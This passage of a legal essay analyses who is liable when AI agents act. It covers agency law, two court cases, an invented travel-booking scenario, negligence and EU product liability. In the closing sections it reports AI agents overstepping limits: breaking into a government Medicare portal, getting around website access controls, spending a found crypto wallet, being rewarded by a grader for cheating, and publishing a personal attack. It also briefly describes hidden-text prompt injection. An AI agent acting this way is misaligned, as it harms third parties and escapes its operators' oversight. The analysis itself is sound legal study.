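Dean Ball, who is not a lawyer, offers a looser proposal in Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay he describes as speculative. He thinks nobody could design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance, and would have courts or a new arbitration body adapt agency law as disputes arise. The user would normally be responsible for everything the software did for her, including crimes, unless it "wildly" exceeded the scope of its "employment". That scope would depend on her prompt, the user agreement and perhaps the provider's standing instructions.

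If a user asks for a flight, for example, an AI agent that books one on an airline's website is within that scope, but one that kidnaps the airline chief's son and demands tickets as ransom is not. Ball accepts that in many cases between these extremes the answer will be "it depends", and that either the user or the developer might be liable.

His approach has the advantage of drawing on centuries of disputes about workers who disobeyed or misunderstood their employers. But the provider writes the user agreement and the standing instructions, and could use them to describe the AI agent's job so broadly that almost nothing the agent did would fall outside it.

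### The case for legal personality

None of these authors would make the AI agent itself a legal person, though the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons".

The law has often given legal personality to things that cannot think. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's examples, including companies, Hindu idols, rivers and the waqf, an Islamic endowment. A company can own property, make contracts and pay damages. If an AI agent could do the same, a victim might be able to claim against the agent's own funds or insurance without first proving which of several companies was at fault.

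Legal personality might be most useful when there is nobody else to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) introduces an essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson about AI agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution. An agent's creator might be dead or living in a country the courts can't reach. A shell company with no money might own the agent, or a long chain of agents might hide where it came from.

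The main objection is that an AI agent without assets cannot pay. In June 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari raised it against President Javier Milei of Argentina, who wants to let AI agents own and manage companies. Harari asked what the law could do to something with no money to lose and no body to imprison. A judgment against Heyneman's AI agent would be worthless unless someone had given it money beforehand.

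Cowen and Pearson explore whether to require untethered agents to hold capital. This would answer the objection up to the amount held, but someone would have to enforce the requirement. A person who releases an AI agent from beyond the courts' reach is unlikely to fund it voluntarily. Banks and online marketplaces could refuse to deal with agents that had no capital, but an agent could still do harm elsewhere.

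Rajagopalan argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. Companies, idols and rivers have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human behind it, and legal personality alone would not provide that human.

Milei sent a bill on "non-human corporations" to Argentina's Senate in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that each one would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. According to Gervais and Nay, an AI system can already run a limited liability company in several US states without continuous human oversight. The company is the legal person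 and can hold the assets, so the software does not need legal personality.

In work summarised by The Regulatory Review, Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would design agents used in high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions. This might prevent some harm, but victims would still need a person or company to compensate them for the rest.

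### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline said it did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

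Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

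The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the answer, because an employer is generally liable for what its staff carelessly tell customers in the course of their work. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that provided information but did not negotiate or buy anything. But a company that uses an AI agent to serve customers would find it at least as hard to deny responsibility for what the agent does.

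Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

### Mobley v. Workday

The Air Canada case concerned the company's responsibility for a chatbot on its own website. Workday, by contrast, supplies software that other companies use to recruit staff. Derek Mobley alleges that its screening tools rejected his applications for more than 100 jobs and discriminated against him based on race, age and disability.

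The US statutes he relies on cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, allowed his claims to continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) calls the decision a landmark.

Lin's reasoning depended on what employers had delegated. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), she noted that Mobley had allegedly received several rejections in the middle of the night, which suggested that the software was making decisions itself. She saw no meaningful difference between human and software decision-makers for this purpose, because a vendor would otherwise escape liability when employers handed discriminatory screening to its program. But she reasoned that many software vendors are not agents,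 because employers have delegated no traditional functions to them. For example, a company that sells a recruiter a spreadsheet has not taken over any hiring.

The legal agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages. PYMNTS describes the theory as treating Workday's screening tool as the employers' agent, but the tool is how Workday allegedly does the work that employers have delegated to it. The ruling is therefore consistent with the Restatement's position that a program cannot be an agent.

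Agency normally makes a principal responsible for an agent, but Mobley relies on it to sue the agent itself. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June 2026 Lin confirmed this approach for the claims under California law. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, but Lin held that it can be directly liable for its own part in the hiring decisions.

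In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have since done so. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could resolve the main issue, whether Workday's system disadvantaged people over 40, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. HR Dive reports that in 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring this kind of age claim.

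On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

Workday says in its filings that it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the applicants challenge. Each customer chooses which features to switch on, and Workday says recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. It therefore argues that a court could assess agency only job by job. It also says the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

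The argument about agency has some force, because the test depends on what each employer delegated. A recruiter who reads every application and glances at a score has delegated much less than one who lets software send rejections overnight. The same distinction would work against the provider of an AI agent that reads applications, interviews candidates and rejects them without human review, since the provider could hardly claim that it had only supplied information to a recruiter.

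### The employee who departs from the job

An employer is not liable for everything an employee does. Under the Restatement, an act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct, which lawyers call a "frolic", that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ball gives the example of a man hired to move furniture who hits a car while out buying packing tape for the job and a lottery ticket.

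The frolic rule would seldom help a user whose AI agent chose a bad method of reaching her goal, because AI agents do not run personal errands such as buying themselves lottery tickets. Even the Davos sponsorship was a way of getting Heyneman into the event. If he had been an employer and the AI agent his employee, the sponsorship agreement would have looked like an overzealous attempt to do the job.

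DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee on a frolic. In her view, a malfunctioning program has the same consequences for its user as any other faulty equipment, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated the malfunction. Ball's exception for wild departures would sometimes release the user. DeMott's rule is more predictable for people who deal with AI agents, but it can be harsh on a user who could not have prevented the malfunction.

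It would be particularly harsh if someone had tampered with the AI agent's instructions. The law professor Christoph Busch warns that hidden text on a website can trick AI agents into acting against their users' wishes. Such text could, for example, cause an employer's AI travel agent to send staff passport numbers to a fraudster. A human assistant who sent them because he believed the fraudster would still have been trying to do his job, while one who took a bribe would not. Software that follows hidden text does not clearly resemble either.

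The employment comparison also leaves it unclear who the employer is. Under the Restatement, an agent is an employee for vicarious liability if the principal can control how the agent does the work, even if she does not use that control. The user of an AI agent sets the goal and leaves most of the means to the software, so she is more like a taxi passenger, who is not usually liable for the driver's carelessness. The provider has more influence over the means because it writes the standing instructions and decides which services the AI agent can use. Applied strictly, the test would often make the provider, rather than the user, the employer.

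### Loyalty and the provider's own interests

An agent's duty of loyalty is strict. Under the Restatement, he may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with his work for the principal, or use her confidential information for his own purposes. The principal can consent to either, but only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect her decision. A human travel agent who owed these duties could not secretly take commission from the hotels he recommended.

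If the provider owed this duty to the user, it would be breached by many of the conflicts discussed earlier, such as steering her towards hotels that pay commission or using her private conversations to train a new model. Seng and Tan doubt that software can owe fiduciary duties, or that anyone could meaningfully enforce them against it. The software also does not receive the commission, so the duty would be useful only if it bound the provider.

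*Mobley* suggests that the provider might be a legal agent, since a company can be one even though its software cannot. A traveller could argue that the provider had agreed to find a hotel on her behalf and under her instructions. The provider would probably reply that it had only supplied software, and its terms might deny that it was her agent. That denial would not be conclusive, because courts look at the actual relationship, but she would still have to show that the provider had agreed to act under her control. Her ability to change the AI agent's instructions or stop the task is evidence that she controls the software, but less clearly that she controls the company.

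Christina Lee, another law professor whose work The Regulatory Review covers, calls developers "shadow principals" because their influence over AI agents is lasting but hidden. She argues that developers fall outside the existing categories of agency law, which leaves courts without a clear basis for imposing some duties on them. She would adapt the duty of loyalty to account for them.

Under the Restatement, a human agent who acts for two principals in a transaction between them must tell each about the other, disclose the facts that would reasonably affect their decisions and deal fairly with both. An AI agent that works for a traveller while following its provider's commercial instructions is in a similar position, but the provider would have to make the disclosure.

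According to The Regulatory Review, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl want developers to use agency law's idea of loyalty when designing AI agents, and to build agents that can explain their plans before they act. A traveller could then reject a hotel before the AI agent booked it. The explanation would protect her from a conflict of interest only if it mentioned any commission on the booking, which the provider may prefer not to disclose.

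## One booking classified under every category

The six categories are easier to compare on a single set of facts, so this section uses one invented example. Ilse and her friend Marek want to spend four nights in Lisbon in May. Ilse pays a flat monthly fee for a personal AI agent that runs on its provider's servers, so every request to an airline or hotel comes from the provider's computers. The AI agent's memory holds her card number and passport details for both of them, because Marek sent her his for an earlier trip. Under the provider's terms, the AI agent is the customer's tool and the provider is only a data processor.

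The trip can go three ways:

- Named booking: Ilse picks the flight and the hotel herself, and the AI agent books them.
- Open booking: Ilse gives only the dates and a budget of €900, and the AI agent picks.
- Forbidden booking: Ilse gives the same dates and budget but rules out non-refundable fares. To save €160, the AI agent buys one anyway, from a reseller that neither she nor the provider has heard of, and sends the reseller Marek's passport details.

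AI agents have departed from their instructions in stranger ways. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic instructed its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit in 2025. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

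No single court would apply all six categories to Ilse's trip. The results below are predictions based on EU law for conduit, host and processor status and on US law for the rest. Software cannot be a legal agent, so the last row shows what Ilse's authorisation would have covered if a human assistant had made the booking.

| Category | Named booking | Open booking | Forbidden booking |
|---|---|---|---|
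| Conduit | Arguable for the step that sends Ilse's details to the companies she named, but not for the memory | No, because the software picks the recipients | No, for the same reason |
| Host | Yes, for the stored details | Yes for the stored details, no for the choice of flight and hotel | Yes for the stored details, no for sending them to the reseller |
| Processor | A good claim | Doubtful, unless Ilse settled what kinds of company could receive the data | Weak. The provider is either a controller or a processor that went beyond its instructions |
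| Tool | The booking is Ilse's act. Who entered the airline's website is unsettled | The same | The same for the purchase and the reseller's website. Whether sending the passport details was also her act is open |
| Electronic agent | The contract binds Ilse | The contract binds Ilse | The contract binds Ilse, unless the reseller had reason to know that she had ruled out the fare and the applicable law gives relief |
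| Legal agent | Within her authorisation | Within it, if the choices were reasonable | Outside it for the fare, and probably for the passport details |

### Why the results change

The provider is in a worse position in the open booking than in the named one, even though nothing went wrong in either. Conduit and processor status both depend on who chose the recipients of the information. Ilse chose them in the named booking, and the provider's software chose them in the open one.

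Losing conduit status makes little practical difference to the provider. That exemption covers liability for the information a company transmits, and an airline that receives a correct booking has no complaint about it. Processor status matters more, because without it the provider would need its own legal basis for using Marek's passport number.

The result for hosting hardly changes, because the same details are stored in the same memory throughout. The choice of flight falls outside hosting because no user asked the provider to store the fares. This would be true even if choosing flights within Ilse's budget were a neutral service to her, as the provider might argue. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* supports part of that argument, noting that the EU's highest court still accepts its earlier decision in *YouTube and Cyando*, under which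 a platform can recommend videos according to users' profiles and remain a host.

The results for a legal agent are the same for the named and open bookings because agency law allows for incomplete instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that an agent's actual authority includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. Ilse's budget likewise implies permission to choose a hotel, though perhaps not one an hour outside Lisbon.

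Implied authority does not cover the forbidden booking, because no assistant could reasonably think that a request for refundable fares allowed a non-refundable one. The contract probably still binds Ilse, because the reseller saw only an ordinary order. Her instruction not to buy such a fare never left the provider's servers.

The forbidden booking also involves two acts, the purchase of a ticket and the disclosure of Marek's passport details. The rules on electronic agents cover only the purchase, and data protection law covers only the disclosure. A court could therefore require Ilse to pay for the ticket and hold the provider responsible for the disclosure without contradicting itself.

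### Mistaking the request for the choices

A provider that wants to be classified as a conduit or processor will argue that Ilse started the task and everything else followed from her request. This is fair for the booking where she named the hotel, but it misclassifies the open one, where her request explains why a booking was made but not why that hotel was chosen. The provider gains most from this error, and sellers also gain because they could always hold the customer to the deal.

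The law firm Bristows treats this as a problem for the first step of a data protection analysis. Its *Spotlight on agentic AI* asks who the controller is when an AI agent decides the purposes and means of processing. The AEPD offers a useful starting point by tracing an AI agent's access to personal data to three possible origins: the system's design, its configuration, and its users' prompts. In the open booking, the dates and budget come from Ilse's prompt. If the AI agent prefers large hotel chains because of a standing instruction, the choice of hotel comes from the provider's configuration.

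The opposite error is to treat Ilse as a bystander because she chose none of the steps. Yao comes closer to this view by comparing the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. Under that comparison, Ilse would be liable for the software's methods only if she controlled them or knowingly approved them. The comparison fits the forbidden booking, where she expressly ruled out what the software did.

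But Noam Kolt, as summarised in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), identifies a perverse incentive in agency law. A principal's liability for an AI agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal exercises, so a principal could avoid liability by failing to control the agent. Ilse might be responsible for an error she overlooked if she checked every plan, but might avoid responsibility altogether if she never checked any. Yao partly addresses this problem by accepting that a user who knowingly gives an agent blanket authority to spend or sign contracts may share the blame.

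The best evidence is the interaction log, Yao's term for a timestamped record of the user's inputs, the AI agent's outputs and intermediate reasoning, and its calls to outside services. The log would show whether the AI agent displayed the fare before booking, and whether Ilse approved. To settle whether the provider is a conduit, a court would also have to interpret the word "initiate" in Article 4 of the DSA. If it held that a user who makes an open-ended request initiates every message that follows, the provider in the open booking would meet one of the article's three conditions but still fail the one on choosing the recipient.

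### Mistaking the computer's location for responsibility

The provider's computers contact the airline in all three bookings. If the airline has told the provider to keep its AI agent off the website, the provider lacks its best defence under US hacking law, even in the named booking, where Ilse chose everything. If the same software had run in her browser instead, as Perplexity's does, the provider would have a good defence even in the forbidden booking, which went against what she wanted.

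The location of the computer is therefore weak evidence of who made the decisions. The law firm Shumaker concludes from the Perplexity ruling that a system's architecture could be critical to future liability, more so than the label "agentic AI". This is sound advice about statutes that punish access to a computer, but in contract, negligence or data protection law it would let a company change its responsibilities by having the customer's laptop make the final click. Providers that can afford to redesign their products would gain. Ropes & Gray already advises AI companies to consider their architecture carefully, because designs in which the user's device contacts the website are less likely to raise concerns under hacking law. Website owners gain from the opposite error of treating a provider as an intruder just because the customer rented a computer from it.

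Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, cites *Cablevision*, a case that could help providers that run AI agents in the cloud. The company ran a video recorder as a remote service, and the court held that the customers made the stored copies because they had pressed the button. Ilse does something similar in the named booking, when she tells a remote computer to buy a particular seat. The comparison is much weaker for the forbidden booking, since she never told the computer to buy that fare.

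A provider that defeats an unauthorized-access claim may still lose for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray points out that hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages was probably not hacking, but the trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. An airline could likewise rely on its terms of use, whichever computer sent the request.

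Settling the access question would require an appeal court ruling on an AI agent that runs on its provider's servers. The airline's traffic records would make the technical facts easy to prove.

### Mistaking the contract's label for the role

The provider calls itself a processor in its terms, but a regulator would look at its actual role. According to the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, that role depends on who has "genuine, real-life influence and control" over the purposes and means of processing. The ICO adds that the roles of developer and deployer do not always match those of controller and processor.

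For Ilse's trip, the most important fact is who decided which companies could receive passport details. If the provider let her limit the AI agent to airlines and hotels, and the software kept to that limit, the label fits. If the provider's settings let the software send passport details to any website that requested them, the provider strongly influenced the result, and Ilse may not have known there was anything to decide.

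Influence alone may not be enough to make a provider a controller. The Association of British Investigators notes that recent EU cases describe a controller as someone who "exerts influence" over the processing for its own purposes. It thinks a court might treat a tool's supplier as a controller if the tool profoundly affects people's fundamental rights. A provider that receives only a flat fee can argue that it had no purpose of its own in sending Marek's details to a reseller. That argument fails if the reseller pays the provider a commission or if the provider trains its models on Ilse's bookings.

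The user's role is just as uncertain. *A Matter of (Joint) control* (van Mil and Quintais, 2022) concludes that people who use Google Assistant at home would probably be joint controllers with Google and outside developers for at least the collection and possible transmission of other people's data. On that view, Ilse shares responsibility for Marek's passport details even though she never sent them to the reseller. Van Mil and Quintais consider users' joint control a sign that the rules reach too far, and question whether the rules are desirable.

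Ilse's best defence is the exemption for household activities, which should cover a holiday with a friend. She would lose it if she used the data commercially or made them public, according to *What is the household exemption?* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

Classifying the provider as a processor benefits the provider and disadvantages Marek, because it places the controller's duties on a customer who may be exempt from them. The provider's settings, its use of the data and any payment from the reseller would decide many cases. In the others, the CJEU would need to rule on whether a company that supplies an AI agent to a private household can be a processor when its software chooses the recipients and the household has no duties as controller.

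### Mistaking a binding contract for fault

If a court holds Ilse to the non-refundable ticket, the provider might argue that the AI agent's conduct was legally hers, and so any carelessness was hers too. But whether the order binds her is a separate question from whether she is responsible for the agent's carelessness. Contract law attributes the order to her mainly to protect a seller who could not see her instructions. That reason does not apply to Marek, who bought and sold nothing and whose passport details would be equally exposed whether or not the ticket was valid.

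The same confusion can hurt sellers. If the provider designed the software badly, Ilse might claim that the purchase was the provider's mistake and that she owes the reseller nothing. An honest reseller would then lose a sale because of a defect it could not have discovered. Ilse should instead bring her complaint about the design against the provider.

Fault depends on what each person did. Yao mainly asks whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to check a major commitment before the AI agent made it. If Ilse approved a prompt that showed "non-refundable" beside the price, her approval would count against her. If the AI agent showed her only a confirmation after paying, she had no such chance. A user who had switched off every prompt and allowed unlimited spending would be in a weaker position than Ilse in either case.

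The AEPD describes a minimum safeguard that could help a court judge the provider's design. Under this "Rule of 2", nobody should let an AI agent do all three of the following without supervision:

- process information from sources that nobody controls
- access sensitive information
- take actions automatically

The AI agent in the forbidden booking did all three. It read an unknown reseller's website, had access to passport numbers, and sent one without asking. Ilse could use this as evidence of careless design, since a single confirmation step would have prevented the combination. But the rule is security guidance that the AEPD addressed to organisations, excluding domestic use. It does not by itself establish that a provider owed Ilse or Marek a legal duty.

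Some liabilities also depend on a state of mind. Shumaker observes that when a statute refers to what a person "knows" or "intends", courts may have to decide whose knowledge or intention to connect with the software's act. Ilse's contract does not establish that she had either, since she may be bound to pay the reseller without having known that it existed.

Providers would gain most if attributing an agent's purchase to the customer also counted as evidence that the customer was at fault. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Perplexity case does not help them here, because the court expressly left tort claims open. A judgment that held a customer to a contract and then separately assessed the provider's carelessness would settle the question more clearly than another decision about access. In Ilse's case, the decisive facts would be the approval settings she chose and what the screen showed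 her before the payment.

### Gaps and overlaps

When several people each deny responsibility, they usually cannot all be right. There is a gap, where nobody is responsible, only if all their defences can succeed at the same time. If one person's successful defence makes another person responsible, there is no gap, and the dispute is about who is responsible. There is an overlap if two or more people are responsible at once.

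Who must pay the fare for the forbidden booking depends on how the court classifies the AI agent. Ilse argues that she never authorised the purchase, and the provider argues that it only supplied her with a tool. If the AI agent is her tool, the purchase is hers and her defence fails. If the court instead applies the limits of agency law, Ilse may not be bound, and the reseller cannot sue the software for exceeding its authority, as it could sue a human agent. The reseller is then left with no one to recover the fare from if the court releases Ilse because her agent had no authority and releases the provider because the same software was only a tool. The court can avoid this by using one category consistently, or by asking whether the provider itself was the agent.

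Even consistent classification can leave nobody with a controller's duties to Marek for his passport details. The household exemption may release Ilse, and the provider may be a processor. If both defences succeed, Marek is in the same position as the uncle whose diabetes an AI agent mentioned to a restaurant. This can happen even in the named booking, where the AI agent did exactly what Ilse asked. A processor must still keep the data secure, and an airline or reseller becomes a controller of what it receives, but those duties do not replace the missing controller's duties while the details are in the AI agent's memory.

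Rules that require knowledge or intention can leave another gap, as in the earlier example of a colleague's airline password. A law against knowingly passing on someone's passport details without permission would apply to a human assistant who chose to send them, but it would not apply to anyone in the forbidden booking. This gap is partly deliberate, since such a law is also meant to excuse a person who sends the details by accident.

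The disclosure to the reseller is more likely to create overlapping responsibility under data protection law. The provider may be responsible as a controller, or as a processor that exceeded its instructions. The reseller is responsible for what it does with the details, and Ilse may be a joint controller if the household exemption does not apply. Van Mil and Quintais identify the division of responsibility between joint controllers as a further difficulty with virtual assistants. Two people can also be liable to different claimants without conflict, as when Ilse owes the reseller for the ticket and the provider owes Ilse for its faulty software.

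Overlaps are better for Marek than gaps, but he may not notice the difference at first. Ilse knows what she asked for, the provider has the log, and only the reseller knows what happened to his passport number afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands. They argue that the EU AI Act assumes clearly separated roles, and that duties based on what providers disclose do not adequately address responsibility spread across several companies. They are writing about regulation, but the same division of knowledge would make it hard for Marek to decide whom to sue.

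*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes requiring AI agents to register before they can do business, each linked to a responsible legal person. This would help if the unknown reseller turned out to be an AI agent with no traceable owner. It would not settle who has the controller's duties for Marek's passport details in the named booking, because Ilse, the provider and the airline are all easy to identify already. That would take a rule that assigns those duties to one of them before the details leave the AI agent's memory.

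## Who answers when an AI agent does what no one asked

Ilse's forbidden booking is fictional, but AI companies have reported many real cases of AI agents taking steps nobody requested. The case with the fullest public record is from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on the public health system.

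The agent got the portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past training and test runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found the message the following afternoon. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the agency might not have discovered the breach without that email. OpenAI has confirmed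 that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted responsibility, apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed the websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese sought urgent advice on whether the company had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

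OpenAI had trained the model, set the task and run the agent, so it could not blame a customer or a supplier. Its liability was still uncertain because the offences require a particular state of mind.

Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a law firm's note on similar incidents in July, identifies two relevant sections of Australia's Criminal Code, section 477.2 on unauthorised modification of data and section 478.1 on unauthorised access to restricted data. The latter requires that a person intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on spending, and the company appears to have learned of the breach almost two months later.

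In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit" for this kind of offence. Software cannot have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor must prove that the person or company that deployed it had them. Hattie expects this to be very difficult when the software did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

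The Criminal Code might help a prosecutor because it lets a court find that a company intended an offence if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the conduct. But an employee, agent or officer must normally have carried out the physical act, and software is probably not an "agent" in this sense, for the same reason it cannot be a legal agent. The prosecutor might therefore have to argue that the staff who started the task caused the access themselves.

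Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, objected to OpenAI's description of the models as "misaligned", because developers program them to overcome obstacles. Her criticism of the word is fair, and it suggests that the risk came from a deliberate design choice, though a company can want a persistent agent without wanting it to break into a government server.

A civil claim would face a different problem, since the breach caused little measurable loss. The portal held mostly non-sensitive data, and the information the agent took has since become public. If the agent had reached patients' records, the patients could have considered suing under Australia's new law on serious invasions of privacy. Sparke Helmore warns that an individual might be unable to prove that the AI company was reckless, or even to find out what it had done.

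### OpenAI's published reports

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published reports of 19 incidents, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around the controls that had blocked its first request. In another, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to pay for something it needed to finish a task.

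In both cases, the model's written reasoning included doubts about permission or ethics before the model went ahead. In the second, the model concluded that the money in the wallet was "effectively abandoned". If an employee had written this reasoning, a prosecutor could use it as evidence that the employee knew he might be taking someone else's money. But OpenAI discovered the payment about three months later, so the reasoning is very weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew at the time.

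They may be more useful as evidence of careless training. In the hospital bed task, a second AI model graded the agent's work and marked some of the responses correct despite how the agent had obtained the data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that when a grader misses cheating and rewards it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. A claimant could therefore point to the grading, which the company controlled, instead of trying to find intention in the software.

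Similar things happen outside AI companies. Yao recounts a February 2026 report by a software maintainer who had rejected a coding agent's contribution. In response, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose changes and write blog posts with little supervision, and had not read the attack before it was published.

OpenAI's reports are the company's own accounts, and many concern models in training or testing. They show that AI agents sometimes do what nobody asked, but not how often this happens to paying customers.

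### Negligence and foreseeable harm

Negligence is the most general ground for a claim because it does not depend on classifying the software. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. The defendant can be the model developer, the provider, the deployer or the user.

Yao identifies foreseeability as the weak point. A developer cannot predict which error a model will make on a new input, and a user cannot predict which steps an AI agent will choose. If nobody could foresee how the harm would happen, each can argue that the harm was too remote from their own actions.

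However, courts do not usually require anyone to foresee the details. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps in an Edinburgh street. Two boys went exploring, a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, and one boy was severely burned. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not.

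On the same reasoning, the provider of a shopping agent need only have foreseen that an agent with a saved payment card might buy the wrong thing, not that it would buy 101 packs of dog food. Some scholars argue more generally that AI's failures to follow human intentions are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this can help establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not show how to divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a user who could all have foreseen the same general risk.

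Each published incident strengthens the next claimant's case. After OpenAI's reports, a company that gives a persistent agent open access to the internet can hardly claim it couldn't have foreseen the agent getting around a website's controls. The dispute then turns to what precautions the company should have taken.

Some incidents involve mistakes that a court could judge without knowing much about AI. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model had compromised the systems of three organisations from a partner's test environment. According to Sparke Helmore, there was a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access. Failing to check this looks like ordinary carelessness, though a court might have to decide whether Anthropic or its partner should have checked.

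The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which suggests the precaution was practical. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, but can use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

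A commercial AI travel agent has to be online to book anything, so disconnecting it is not an option. A court would instead consider spending limits, lists of approved sellers, confirmation before payment, and monitoring. This makes negligence less predictable for providers, because the standard of reasonable care depends on what other companies do and how quickly the technology changes.

The larger limitation for many users is that English and US courts generally do not award negligence damages for purely financial loss between strangers. They make exceptions, for example when a company takes responsibility for the information it gives, as Air Canada did through its chatbot. Ilse could argue that her provider took on similar responsibility for her money, or sue under her contract if its terms allow. Either claim would be harder for the Swiss businessman in the Davos case because he had no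 relationship with the provider.

### Defective software under the EU directive

Product liability does not require proof that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but an update that substantially modifies an older AI agent can bring it under the new rules.

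The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An AI agent's provider counts as its manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

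**The test for a defect.** A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to learn after release, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

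This deals with unpredictability more directly than negligence does. A provider could still argue that one bad decision does not make an AI agent defective, because nobody is entitled to expect perfect software. That argument is stronger if the agent made a rare misreading of an ambiguous request than if it ignored a clear safety instruction.

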